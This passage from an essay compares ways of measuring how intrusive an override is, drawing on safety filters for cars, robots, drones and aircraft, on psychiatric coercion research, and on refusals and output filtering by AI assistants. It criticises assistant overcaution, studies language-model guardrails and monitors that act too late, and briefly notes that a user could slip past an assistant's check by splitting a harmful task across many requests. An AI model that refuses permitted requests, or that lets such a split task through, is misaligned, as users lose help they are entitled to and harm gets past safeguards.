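Another approach is to look at what people can still choose. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, ranks public health measures on an "intervention ladder", with doing nothing at the bottom. The higher a measure stands, the stronger the justification it needs. Byskov adapts the ladder to infectious disease:

| Rung, from most to least restrictive | Example |
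|---|---|
| Eliminate choice | Isolate infected patients by force |
| Restrict choice | Limit access to public spaces during an outbreak |
| Guide choice through disincentives | Fine parents who don't bring children for check-ups |
| Guide choice through incentives | Subsidise tests and screening |
| Change the default | Vaccinate children unless their parents opt out |
| Enable choice | Offer regular health consultations |
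| Provide information | Run a campaign on good hygiene |
| Do nothing, or monitor | – |

The top two rungs take options away. Most of the others leave every option in place and make one of them easier or more attractive. Byskov points out that this difference can disappear in practice, because a fine that a rich family could easily afford may leave a poor one with no real choice.

He calls this a quantitative reading of "least restrictive", on which a measure is more restrictive the more options it removes or the harder it pushes people towards a particular option. This reading gives sensible answers in simple cases. For example, a rule that bars a man with an infectious disease from going to work is less restrictive than one that bars him from both going to work and seeing his friends.

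The ladder is less useful for comparing one override with another, because almost everything that replaces or blocks an action belongs on the top two rungs. Warnings belong near the bottom, so an alarm ranks below a brake, but the ladder doesn't help anyone choose between two kinds of braking.

Counting is also hard when options form a continuous range. A speed limiter removes infinitely many speeds, so a designer would have to measure the share of the range it removes, and that share depends on the scale. Capping a car at 30 km/h when it could have done 60 removes half its range of speeds. But braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the same cap removes three quarters of its range of braking distances.

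Counting the options an override removes reveals a restriction that measuring its corrections misses. Suppose a limiter keeps a car from exceeding 130 km/h, and its owner never drives faster than 120. The limiter never corrects her, so the size, frequency and duration of its corrections are all zero. But she has lost the option of going faster in an emergency, and someone else now decides whether she gets it back.

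### Which options were worth having

Byskov objects to counting options mainly because some freedoms matter much more than others. Losing the freedom to care for one's children is much worse than losing one of two equally good brands of washing liquid, though each loss removes one option. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who found it odd to consider someone choosing between "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" as free as someone choosing between "good", "excellent" and "superb".

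He also objects that some interventions give people more freedom, even though the ladder ranks them as more intrusive than doing nothing. If a family can't afford a vaccine, a subsidy gives them a choice they didn't have. A defender of the ladder might answer that it measures only interference, and that nobody was stopping the family before. Byskov replies that being left alone to choose a vaccine means little to someone who can't get one. This seems right about subsidies, but it applies less to overrides, because an override rarely gives the person it corrects a new option at the moment it acts.

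A third complaint, which Byskov takes from the bioethicist Angus Dawson, is that freedom isn't the only thing at stake. Doing nothing is the ladder's bottom rung, yet in an outbreak it would need more justification than acting. He thinks the ladder still works if people use it only to compare measures that are equal in other respects, such as effectiveness and fairness.

He proposes instead a qualitative reading based on Sen's idea of capabilities, people's real opportunities to do things or live in certain ways. On this reading, officials should ask whether a measure restricts freedoms worth protecting. They could start from a short list that applies to everyone, such as access to health care, food and housing, and then consider who is affected. Isolation restricts a disabled woman who depends on her family's care more than it restricts someone who can look after herself, although both formally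 lose the same options. Similarly, a health check at a local clinic adds an option only for people who can get there.

Byskov agrees that the number of choices matters, and claims only that restrictiveness can't be reduced to that number. Supporters of counting might reply that they already allow for concerns like equality. Byskov answers that if those concerns come first, their view is no longer really quantitative, and if the number of options comes first, the original objections return.

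The qualitative reading is more plausible than counting, but someone has to decide which freedoms are valuable. A health ministry can consult the public and publish its reasons, but a car can't detect that its driver is speeding because his wife is in labour. The size measure at least starts from the driver's own choice, and so assumes that the option he picked was worth something to him. It doesn't measure how much, so it rates the same correction as equally intrusive for an ambulance driver and a joyrider.

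### Control as drivers feel it

Researchers can also ask people how an override felt, whether it braked a car, locked a room or refused a request. Oh and colleagues did this with 83 people, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated BMW around Silverstone, a British racing circuit, and had a slower car to overtake.

Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned group, and another five without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the minimal-deviation filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that the unassisted drivers might also think a computer was helping. Whenever a filter acted, arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of its correction. Both filters used the same learned value function, so they differed only in how they intervened.

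| | Minimal-deviation filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with the filter acting | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average correction | 0.184 | 0.305 |
| Drivers' sense of control | Higher | Lower |

In a ten-minute session, those shares come to about three minutes of intervention for the minimal-deviation filter and two for the last-resort filter. The last-resort filter is therefore less intrusive by duration, but its corrections are larger. Both filters' average corrections are small on the scale used here, where swinging steering, throttle and brake all from one extreme to the other would be about 3.5. But the last-resort filter made more corrections above 1, which are large.

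The filters' total corrections are hard to compare because Oh and colleagues don't make clear whether their averages include the moments when a filter did nothing. If they do, the minimal-deviation filter corrected about 40% less in total. If they don't, multiplying each average by the share of the time that filter intervened gives 0.056 for the minimal-deviation filter and 0.060 for the last-resort filter, nearly a tie.

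The drivers' answers were clearer. They rated two statements on a five-point scale, "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and its opposite, that the vehicle sometimes wasn't doing what they wanted. Drivers with the minimal-deviation filter felt significantly more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter, whose scores fell from the first session to the second. The minimal-deviation group also found the drive smoother and more satisfying. There was no significant difference in safety between the two filters, so the extra sense of control doesn't seem to have led to more accidents.

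This may be because people mind a few large jolts more than many small nudges. But the last-resort filter may also have been rougher than necessary. The researchers trained the neural network that supplied its replacement actions without rewarding smoothness, whereas they chose the other filter's setting partly because it felt smooth to them. A last-resort filter that took over more gently might have narrowed the gap.

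The unassisted drivers felt most in control, though not significantly more than those with the minimal-deviation filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise agency, but the evidence is too weak to show this. With groups of 29 and 25 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of felt control.

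The study has other limits. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the car brake. The participants were volunteers from one university, each tried only one kind of assistance, and none used it for more than ten minutes. The statement about the vehicle not doing what the driver wanted is ambiguous, since a beginner who skids off the track without any filter could also agree with it. Drivers' answers to the two statements about predictability barely matched, so the finding that the last-resort filter was less predictable than unassisted driving deserves little weight. The answers about control were consistent enough to use.

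### Losing skill

The last five minutes, when everyone drove without help again, suggest a drawback that none of the measures so far would detect. The unassisted group's lap times improved from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest with the filter on, then slowed when it was removed and ended slightly slower than the unassisted group. These differences were not statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues think they suggest that drivers may have relied on the filters instead of learning.

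Chaubey and colleagues found something similar with 66 people who used a joystick to steer a dot through a maze. Everyone did the task twice, once with a controller that made the smallest correction needed to avoid the walls and once without it, and half of them had the controller first. Those who began with the controller were slower when they later steered alone. Practising alone first made no difference to how people did with the controller.

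If this effect is real, people lose something to an override even when it isn't acting. A filter that gently corrects a learner's every mistake might score well on the size of its corrections and on how much control he feels, yet leave him a worse driver than a filter that let him brush the kerb. Having people drive for an hour with each filter, then without it a week later, would be a better test than anything either team ran.

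### When help feels like control

The maze study also shows that people can feel more in control when they actually have less control. Participants rated the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions", where the agent was the dot. Their ratings were significantly higher with the controller, even though it sometimes changed their commands, while the dot obeyed the joystick exactly without it.

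The participants were probably judging whether the dot went where they meant it to go. The dot had momentum, most of them rarely used a joystick, and every collision sent them back to the start or to the last goal they had reached. With the controller, nobody hit a wall, and people finished faster even when Chaubey and colleagues excluded the time lost to collisions. One participant reported taking shorter and more aggressive routes because the controller would prevent a crash.

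Any correction is more intrusive than none if we measure by size, but a good correction is less intrusive than none if we measure by these ratings, since it helps people do what they were trying to do. The ratings come from a single statement, and the only alternative was no help, so they don't show that this controller felt less intrusive than another design would have. They do suggest that when people talk about being in control, they may mean control over the result rather than the joystick.

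People also differ. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki et al., 2026) asked ten people to move a robot arm in virtual reality, picking up three cubes and putting them in a basket without hitting the clutter around them. Each person tried six set-ups, in which the arm ignored obstacles, tried to keep away from them, or treated avoiding them as a firm limit. In half of the set-ups, the computer also blended its own estimate of where the hand should go with the user's.

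When participants ranked the six set-ups, they split between those who preferred no help and those who preferred the most help, in which the computer guided the hand and enforced the limit on collisions. Guidance without the enforced limit got mixed reviews, and people said they had less control when it pulled away from what they intended. Guler and colleagues conclude that quality depends as much on how the help interacts with the user as on how much help there is.

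Ten people are too few to establish that there are two camps, and none of the differences between pairs of set-ups was significant. But if the two camps exist, a designer who relied on average scores would install the set-up with the most help, which scored highest, for everyone, including the people who wanted to be left alone.

Felt control also has a more basic weakness, because people can only report overrides they notice. A car that quietly and slightly reduced its driver's speed might get perfect scores from drivers who would be angry to find out.

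### What patients say about coercion

Researchers have tried to measure how psychiatric patients experience coercion, a far more serious override than a nudge on a steering wheel. Bergk, Flammer and Steinert (2010) argue in "Coercion Experience Scale" (CES) that safety, symptoms and the length of a restriction can't capture how much a patient suffered. They built a questionnaire from research on human rights and interviews with ten patients, then tested it on 102 people whom staff had secluded or mechanically restrained.

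The questionnaire asks how far staff restricted several of the patient's rights and, separately, how the patient experienced each restriction. The answers fell into six groups: humiliation, physical effects such as pain, separation from other people, a bad environment, fear, and coercion, meaning physical force. The two statements most closely tied to humiliation were "Others made decisions" and "Having to obey the orders of others". Bergk and colleagues dropped "No control over the situation" because answers to it didn't fit closely with any one group. A single question about control, like the one in the maze study, would therefore miss much of what these patients minded.

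Georgieva and colleagues used this scale to compare four kinds of intervention among 125 patients. Staff had secluded 62, medicated 18, secluded and medicated 34, and secluded and mechanically restrained 11. Nurses' ratings improved over the next 24 hours in all four groups, with no significant difference in how well the interventions worked. If they did work equally well, the choice between them would depend on which was least intrusive.

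The scale's unadjusted scores gave no clear ranking. The only significant difference was that patients who received medication alone felt less cut off from other people than those who received a combination. After Georgieva and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as sex and age, and for how much pressure staff had used, medication alone was the least distressing overall. It was less humiliating than seclusion, and it caused fewer physical problems than seclusion combined with mechanical restraint.

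This is weak evidence for preferring forced medication. Of the coerced patients, 40% refused to fill in the questionnaire or left hospital before anyone could ask them, and these patients were less well and less cooperative than those who answered. Only 9 to 11 of the patients who had received medication alone gave answers. Staff offered tablets before injecting anyone, and 14 of the 18 patients in the medication-only group took their medication by mouth. The result may therefore reflect the experience of swallowing a tablet under pressure more than that of being held down and injected. Patients also gave their answers to the ward's own nurses, which could have made them more guarded.

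By contrast, *Effects of Seclusion and Restraint in Adult Psychiatry* (Chieze, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that patients seem to accept seclusion better than forced medication, possibly because nothing enters their bodies. Only a few of those studies made this comparison, and patients varied widely in what they found worst. Both teams agree that mechanical restraint is the hardest to bear. Chieze and colleagues also report estimates that between 25% and 47% of patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder after seclusion or restraint. A questionnaire given in the following week would be too early to record this harm.

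Patients' sense of coercion also depends on more than the formal restriction. Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues (2025) reviewed 143 publications in *Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care*. They cite studies in which as many as 74% to 80% of involuntary hospital patients felt coerced, as did 22% to 25% of voluntary patients. Besides legal status, the most consistent influences were relational, such as how staff treated the patient.

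A ward could therefore improve its scores by explaining its decisions and listening to patients, while locking the same doors for the same number of hours. That would be a real improvement, since humiliation is one of the worst parts of coercion. But a patient locked in a room for 21 hours still loses 21 hours of freedom, however kindly the nurses speak to him. A hospital should therefore record both what staff did and how the patient experienced it, without letting a good result on one offset a bad result on the other.

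### When the measures disagree

When measures of intrusiveness conflict, one option is to combine them into a single score. Oh and colleagues did this to check the setting in their minimal-deviation filter that limits how much of the remaining margin the car may use up at each step. They tried ten limits with a computer driving in place of a person. Higher limits made the corrections smaller on average but the ride rougher. They measured the size of the corrections and how abruptly the controls and the car's acceleration changed, rescaled each of the three measures to run from 0 to 1, and added them up with equal weights. The best total came from a limit of 30% of the remaining margin per step, which they had also liked when they tried it themselves.

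Weighting the three measures equally makes smoothness count for twice as much as the size of the correction, because two of the measures are about smoothness. The rescaling also depends on which settings the researchers included. A designer who cared only about size would have let the car use up all its margin before correcting it. This doesn't make the researchers' choice a bad one, but they can't use the total to justify it to a driver who would put up with a rougher ride for smaller corrections.

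A more cautious approach is to compare overrides much as Coenen compares laws, calling one less intrusive than another only when it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. This approach can't rank the two racing filters, but it can rule out bad designs, such as a filter that acts more often, corrects more and feels worse than an equally safe one.

For pairs left unranked, the measure should depend on which of the two reasons for restraint matters more. If the main reason is the risk of error, size and duration matter most, and the last-resort filter's large jolts count heavily against it, even if drivers got used to them. If the main reason is the person's claim to decide, the value of the lost options matters more.

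When only the person being overridden is at risk, designers and doctors can often avoid the ranking problem by asking that person what they prefer. Georgieva and colleagues recommend medication only when staff don't know the patient's preference, and a patient who is well enough can say in advance whether he would rather take a tablet or be put in a locked room. Drivers could use a settings menu to choose between early nudges and late takeovers, as long as both are equally safe for everyone else on the road.

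## When the smallest correction fails

Keeping each correction as small as possible does not guarantee a small total, whichever measure of intrusiveness a designer chooses. Krstic calls minimal-deviation filters myopic because they may do nothing now when a small correction would avoid much larger ones later. They may also leave a machine stuck or intervene too late to prevent harm.

### A robot stuck behind an obstacle

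Suppose a robot starts at (−2, 0), measured in metres, and heads for a goal at (3, 0). A round obstacle of radius 1 m stands at the origin, directly in its way. The robot can move in any direction, and its controller always commands a speed, in metres per second, equal to the distance left to the goal. At the start, the nominal action is therefore 5 m/s straight toward the goal.

The filter measures the margin as h = |x|² − 1, where |x| is the robot's distance from the centre of the obstacle, and uses an α of 1. At the start h is 3, and moving forward at speed u shrinks it at a rate of 4u. The barrier condition becomes:

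4u ≤ 3, so u ≤ 0.75.

The filter cuts the robot's speed from 5 m/s to 0.75 m/s. It allows 0.42 m/s when the robot is 1.5 metres from the obstacle's centre, 0.1 m/s at 1.1 metres, and 0 m/s at the surface, where the controller still commands 4 m/s. Engineers call this a deadlock. The robot stays safe and each correction is the smallest that meets the condition, but the robot never reaches the goal.

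The filter doesn't steer the robot around the obstacle because, on this line, moving sideways would not relax the limit on forward speed at that instant and would only make the correction larger.

A filter that planned ahead could add 3 m/s of sideways speed for the first half second and leave the forward speed alone. The robot would pass the obstacle with about 3 centimetres to spare, and its controller would then take it straight to the goal. Squaring the corrections and adding them up over time gives the detour a total of 3² × 0.5 = 4.5. The deadlocked robot passes that total within 0.3 seconds, and once it is stuck its total grows by 16 every second. Part of this reduction comes from dropping the α of 1, which would forbid such a fast approach. But any detour that reaches the goal has a finite total, while a deadlock's total grows for as long as the controller keeps pushing the robot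 toward the goal.

Only a robot that starts exactly on the line gets stuck here. If it reaches the surface a small distance d to one side, the curve of the obstacle deflects it outwards at 4d per second, while its controller pulls it back at only d per second, so it slides round the obstacle. Ordinary sensor noise would therefore probably free a real robot within seconds, and a human driver would see the obstacle and steer round it.

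### Obstacles that trap whole regions

With other dynamics, the robot drifts back into the deadlock. Notomista and Saveriano (2021), in *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets*, simulate a system whose pull towards its target is six times as strong sideways as forwards. A round obstacle of radius 1 blocks its path, and the system stops against the side facing away from the target, 4 units from the target. If it moves a distance d to one side, the obstacle's curve again deflects it outwards at 4d per second, but its own dynamics now pull it back at 6d per second. The system therefore ends in the same deadlock from a whole region of starting points. In another of their simulations, the obstacle has a hollow facing the system, which traps it.

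In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how common such traps are. They assume a controller that would reach its goal from anywhere without a filter. Adding a minimal-deviation filter can create new resting points, which they call undesired equilibria. These always lie on the edge of the safe set, at points where the nominal motion and the filter's push cancel exactly. Their positions don't depend on α or on which function h the designer uses to describe the same safe set, so changing either one cannot remove them.

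In two dimensions, a single bounded obstacle always leaves at least one undesired equilibrium. Some starting points lead round one side of the obstacle and some round the other, and a start on the dividing line leads round neither. Mestres and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, the number of undesired equilibria is odd, and those the system can escape with a small nudge outnumber those that trap it by exactly one. The best a designer can hope for is therefore a single equilibrium that doesn't trap the system, as in the robot example. If the safe set is itself bounded, like a fenced yard, the number is even and half of the equilibria trap the system, so the best case is none.

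A filtered system can also fail without coming to rest. In one of their three-dimensional examples, it circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, and no choice of h or α prevents this. In two dimensions, a large enough α rules out such loops. They also show that for any linear system with fewer controls than variables, there is some safe set in which its state can grow without limit whatever the controller does.

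One remedy is to adjust the whole design at once. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to tune the nominal controller, the weights on different controls and α together. In their test, a walled area with five oval obstacles, the original design had three traps and one harmless equilibrium. After tuning, only harmless equilibria remained, and every start they sampled led to the goal. This suits a drone better than a car with a human driver, because a designer can change the drone's controller but not the driver's intentions.

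Notomista and Saveriano leave the nominal controller unchanged. Their method redraws the surroundings as an imaginary map on which every obstacle is a ball, moves and shrinks the balls out of the robot's way, and translates the result back into real motion. Deadlocks are still possible, but only in arrangements that have zero probability of occurring at random. Neither team measured total intrusion, but a robot needs correction only until it gets past an obstacle, so a trapped robot needs it indefinitely.

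### Small corrections that add up

A minimal-deviation filter can waste effort even when the machine reaches its goal. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) compared this filter with two that look ahead. They simulated a drone flying past two spherical obstacles and added up each filter's squared corrections over 90 time steps.

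One of these plans 15 steps into the future each time it acts. The other uses a neural network, trained in advance, that estimates how much total correction each situation will still require under the best permitted course. It prefers actions for which:

squared correction now + estimated total afterwards ≤ estimated total from here.

A small correction now is worth making if it reduces the later total by at least as much.

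| Filter | Average total correction, 100 starts | Saving | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimal-deviation | 200.5 | – | 0.3 ms |
| Learned estimate | 101.3 | 49.5% | 3.3 ms |
| 15-step plan | 83.8 | 58.2% | 25 ms |

One flight began with the drone at rest and a command that the safety condition allowed. The ordinary filter made no correction at first, and its total eventually reached 218. The filter with the learned estimate made a correction of 0.72 at once and finished with a total of 93.6, not far above the 74.4 for the best course the researchers could find offline. It also kept the drone 22 centimetres from the obstacles, compared with 6 for the ordinary filter. All the filters enforce the same safety condition, so a bad estimate from the network would cause unnecessary corrections but would not cause a crash if the model of the drone is right.

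This is good evidence that starting earlier can halve the total, at least for a machine. However, the test flights used the same two obstacles as the training flights, and the total adds up squared corrections, which favours many small corrections over a few large ones. A bigger limitation for human drivers is that the estimate assumes a fixed controller whose future commands the filter can predict. If a filter wrongly predicted that the driver who planned to stop 1 metre short of a wall would keep going, it would slow him unnecessarily. Looking ahead therefore reduces intrusion only as far as the filter can predict what the person will do next.

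*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) tested safety filters on a real drone whose controller kept steering it towards a boundary. A filter that minimised only the next correction let the drone come very close, pushed it back hard, and then let it return, so it swung back and forth by 16.3 centimetres on average. Minimising the sum of the next ten corrections instead reduced the swing to 3.6 centimetres. Penalising every abrupt change in the controls would also have smoothed the flight, but it would have altered rapid commands that were safe.

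### Monitors that act too late

All the filters in the simulated drone flights prevented a collision and differed only in how much they intervened. But a monitor that checks only whether the next action will cause harm may fail to prevent it. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h was already certain to crash when it was 15 metres from the obstacle, although the next tenth of a second of driving would have looked harmless.

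In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya and colleagues tested this with language models that steer a simulated car. At each step the model reads a text description of the car's position and the distances to obstacles and road edges, then steers left, right or straight ahead. The researchers built a guardrail, ReGuard, from a monitor and a recovery policy. They trained both on what eventually happened to the car, using a small language model with about a billion parameters.

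For comparison, they trained short-sighted recovery policies by scoring one action at a time. In the realistic version, another language model judged whether each action would keep the car safe. In an idealised version, the scores came from a guardrail with full access to the simulator. Each policy then did all the driving:

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
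| Short-sighted, idealised scores | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted, realistic scores | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The large gap between 77.3% and 44.4% can't be attributed to looking ahead alone. The idealised policy also learned from one action at a time, yet it did better than ReGuard because its scores already reflected what would happen later. The realistic version's main problem was a poor judge. A 2026 model might judge much better than the models available for this study.

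A further test gives clearer evidence about timing. Various language models drove, and a guardrail took over only when its monitor triggered it. Pandya and colleagues paired the idealised recovery policy, which had succeeded 81.9% of the time when it drove throughout, with a monitor trained to detect whether the very next action would cause a failure. The success rate was barely higher than with no guardrail. The recovery policy could drive well, but the monitor triggered it too late to prevent failure. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every language model, because its monitor had learned to trigger its own recovery policy while that policy could still work.

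ReGuard's monitor recognised only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail to save the car, so it often overestimated the policy's ability to recover. Such overestimates reduce the number of interventions, and anyone who only counted interventions would mistake them for restraint.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The one-step monitor had the lowest failure rate when it responded to danger by stopping, which in this test meant ending the simulation before the car could crash. A real car heading for an obstacle keeps moving when its software takes no action. The monitor's success rate was also no higher than with no guardrail, because a car that stops halfway never reaches its goal.

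Refusing to act is a small correction only if the situation stays safe without the action. A filter that blocks a command to start a parked car can leave the car where it is, but one that blocks a steering command on a motorway must still choose a direction for the car. Comparing the number or size of interventions is also misleading when one guardrail prevents the harm and another doesn't, just as a court does not count an ineffective law as a less restrictive alternative.

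The researchers' shopping test shows how a series of sensible steps can still miss a deadline. An AI agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. One untrained model removed cheap items and left expensive ones in. Each removal lowered the total, but after five the cart was still over budget. ReGuard chose items whose removal would bring the cart under budget in time, and it succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The same model without ReGuard's training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the models reliably.

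Removing the most expensive items first usually brings a cart under budget in the fewest steps. This is less intrusive if we count the items removed, but perhaps not if the most expensive item was the one the shopper came for.

In the last test, the guardrail, ReGuard, could only give advice, so it was not an override. A language model played the driver, and ReGuard gave it spoken-style warnings when its intended action looked dangerous. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with a warning at 62.1% of steps. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its instruction in capitals. ReGuard already had the correct action to recommend, so the test measured how well it could persuade. The driver was also simulated, and a person warned at six steps in ten might well stop listening.

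Intervening earlier clearly made these cars safer. It is less certain that it also reduced total intrusion, because the study did not measure the size of the corrections. A reduction seems likely in driving, where a slight early turn can replace a violent swerve, but a guardrail that acts earlier will also act more often when drivers would have corrected course themselves.

### When the model is wrong

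Looking further ahead helps only if the filter can predict how the machine will respond. Suppose the car travelling at 50 km/h has a last-resort filter that assumes the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The filter waits to brake until the car is 19 metres from the obstacle. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h.

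Starting to brake at 24 metres prevents the crash on either road. On the dry road, the override takes control from the driver about a third of a second earlier than necessary. Braking at 4 metres per second squared is then enough, which is gentler but lasts longer. Unlike the sideways push that freed the robot, this margin is not offset by fewer corrections later. It makes almost every intervention somewhat more intrusive to prevent an occasional crash.

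Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues build the margin into the filter's predictions. Their filter tracks every position and speed the drone could have, rather than a single path, given a limit on how wrong the model can be, and keeps all of them within bounds. Uncertainty about one step carries over into the next, so predicting further ahead can require a wider margin. Assuming a large model error makes the filter intervene too often. But the guarantee fails if the true error exceeds the assumed limit, so a designer who assumes a small error takes a risk that the driver cannot see.

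Late, jerky corrections can also make the model less accurate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers may not have measured how a machine responds to such rapid changes, so a chattering filter can push it into conditions where the model's predictions no longer hold. Looking several steps ahead therefore reduces both the intrusion and the risk of error. Adding a margin can also have little downside, as the small buffer in Wang and colleagues' simulated races showed.

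A model can also be accurate about everything the filter checks and still leave something out. Suppose a filter keeps a two-wheeled balancing robot from rolling past a line, but monitors only the position of the wheels. It can hold the wheels behind the line while the robot falls over. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study failures in which the filter maintains its safety condition while some other part of the system grows out of control. They warn that the system might have been stable without the filter.

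Choi and colleagues derive conditions under which the rest of the system stays within limits, and recommend that designers check them before installing a filter. For the balancing robot, designers would need to include its balance in the safety condition, so that the filter slows it well before the line. The corrections would start earlier and might last longer, but a filter that ignores balance seems less intrusive only if the robot's fall is not counted.

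### When the limit moves with the help

Finally, a filter can fail when it measures its corrections from a point that those corrections have moved. Suppose a lane-keeping system may pull a car at most 20 centimetres from the driver's usual line, which it works out from the car's position over the last minute. If a faulty sensor makes it pull the car 20 centimetres to the left, after a minute that position becomes the usual line, and the system can pull another 20. After five minutes the car could be a metre off course, although no correction broke the limit. A user could similarly get round a check on an AI assistant by spreading a harmful task over many requests.

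In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) found this problem in aircraft that add the pilot's commands to an automatic assistant's. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system intervened repeatedly because of faulty sensor data, as an example of how badly such assistance can go wrong.

In their design, a filter corrects the assistant and leaves the pilot's own commands alone. It keeps the pilot's workload within a band, because too much work can overload a pilot and too little can make him lose track of what the aircraft is doing. They calculate workload from how far the pilot moves the controls and how fast:

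workload = (pilot's command)² + (rate of change of the command)².

An earlier method set the band according to the aircraft's actual flight. If the assistant went wrong, it changed the flight, which shifted the band, so the filter kept allowing the faulty help. Uzun and Yildiz instead simulate the same pilot flying without help. They calculate the band from that simulation and also limit how far the real flight may depart from the simulated one. The filter can always meet these limits by switching the assistant off.

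They tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle, with the assistant working normally and then with four faults. The figures show how much the average error changed compared with the pilot flying alone:

| Assistant | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
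| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault. But when the assistant worked properly, the filter was still active 58% of the time and gave up more than half of the benefit. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant fails and how much damage each failure does.

When the assistant drifted or froze, the filter cut its commands almost to zero. These corrections were larger than the earlier method's, and they left the pilot flying much as he would have flown alone. In this case, a designer who tried to preserve the assistant's commands by minimising the change at every step would have interfered more with the pilot.

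The method depends on knowing how the pilot would fly unaided. Uzun and Yildiz use a simple fixed model of a well-trained pilot, but a real pilot may come to rely on the help, as the drivers in the racing study may have. A gust would also move the real aircraft but not the simulated one, and the filter would restrict the assistant as if the assistant had caused the difference. Restarting the simulation from the aircraft's current position would correct for the gust, but restarting it too often would make the limit start to follow the faulty help again.

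## What changes when the override limits a request to an assistant

A minimal-deviation filter can correct a driver because it has information about what the driver just did, how far every other action is from that one, and which actions are safe. All of this information is in doubt when a person types a request to an AI assistant. The assistant can still try to withhold as little as possible, but someone must first define "little" for text.

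### The request or the purpose behind it

Suppose a father whose daughter has just drunk from a bottle of children's painkiller asks an assistant how much would be fatal. He has asked for a number, but his purpose is probably to find out whether she is in danger. An assistant that tells him to call a poisons line at once, without giving the number, stays very close to that purpose even though it provides none of what he requested.

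The literal reading of a request is sometimes plainly wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's public rules for the models behind ChatGPT, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from his final goals. Someone who asks the model to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs, but not necessarily fix them.

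An assistant that relies on a user's purpose has to guess it, and a broad enough guess can make any refusal seem helpful. If the assistant decides that a user asking about a five-day fast "really" wants to be healthy, refusing counts as taking nothing from him. Courts have the same problem when they choose how broadly to describe the aim of a law.

OpenAI warned against both mistakes when it rewrote its rules in October 2026. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company says that a model which only follows instructions literally fails in cases users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what they want replaces their judgement with its own. For example, a model may tell a user that he might regret sending an angry email, but may not treat its prediction of his regret as a decision he has already made. It seems right to measure an override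 the same way, taking the user's request as the nominal action and counting help with his purpose separately. If the father gets good advice instead of the number he asked for, and still wants the number, the assistant has withheld something from him.

A refusal is an override even though it leaves the user where he was before he asked, because an override is measured against what would have happened without it. Without the limit, the assistant would have answered. Askell and colleagues also see a downside to refusing, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". The harm prevented has to be measured against the same baseline, so if the user can find the instructions he asked for with a quick search, refusing him prevents less harm than it seems to.

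### How far apart two replies are

Replies have no agreed order of closeness like the one for speeds, where everyone agrees that 2 m/s is closer to 3 m/s than 1 m/s is. "Take one tablet every six hours" differs by one word from "take one tablet every six minutes", which could kill someone. Deleting the only number in a long answer about dosage might remove all of the danger, or everything a nurse needed. Translating the answer into French changes nearly every word but removes neither the danger nor the information the nurse needed.

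One attempt to do better uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, so it also gives a probability to every complete reply. Engineers can measure how much a filter shifts these probabilities with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

shift = the sum, over all replies, of q × ln(q / p)

where p is a reply's probability without the filter and q its probability with it. The shift is zero if the filter changes nothing. Developers who train models on human ratings often penalise the same quantity, to stop the model drifting too far from how it wrote before.

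On this measure, the smallest correction has an exact answer. If the filter must never let a harmful reply through, it should delete the harmful replies and scale up all the others in proportion. The shift is then −ln(S), where S is the probability that the model's reply would have been safe anyway. The filter can do this one word at a time:

new probability of a word = old probability × (chance of a safe reply after that word ÷ chance of a safe reply now).

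Those chances serve a similar purpose to the safety value function V, because they account for how the reply will end. A filter that checked only the next word could let the model start a sentence that has no safe ending. *From Refusal to Recovery* mentions several recent methods, inspired by control engineering, that steer a model's text towards safer replies.

But the smallest shift can be a poor result for the user. Suppose that, for some request, a model would give one of three replies:

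| Reply | Without the filter | After the smallest shift |
|---|---|---|
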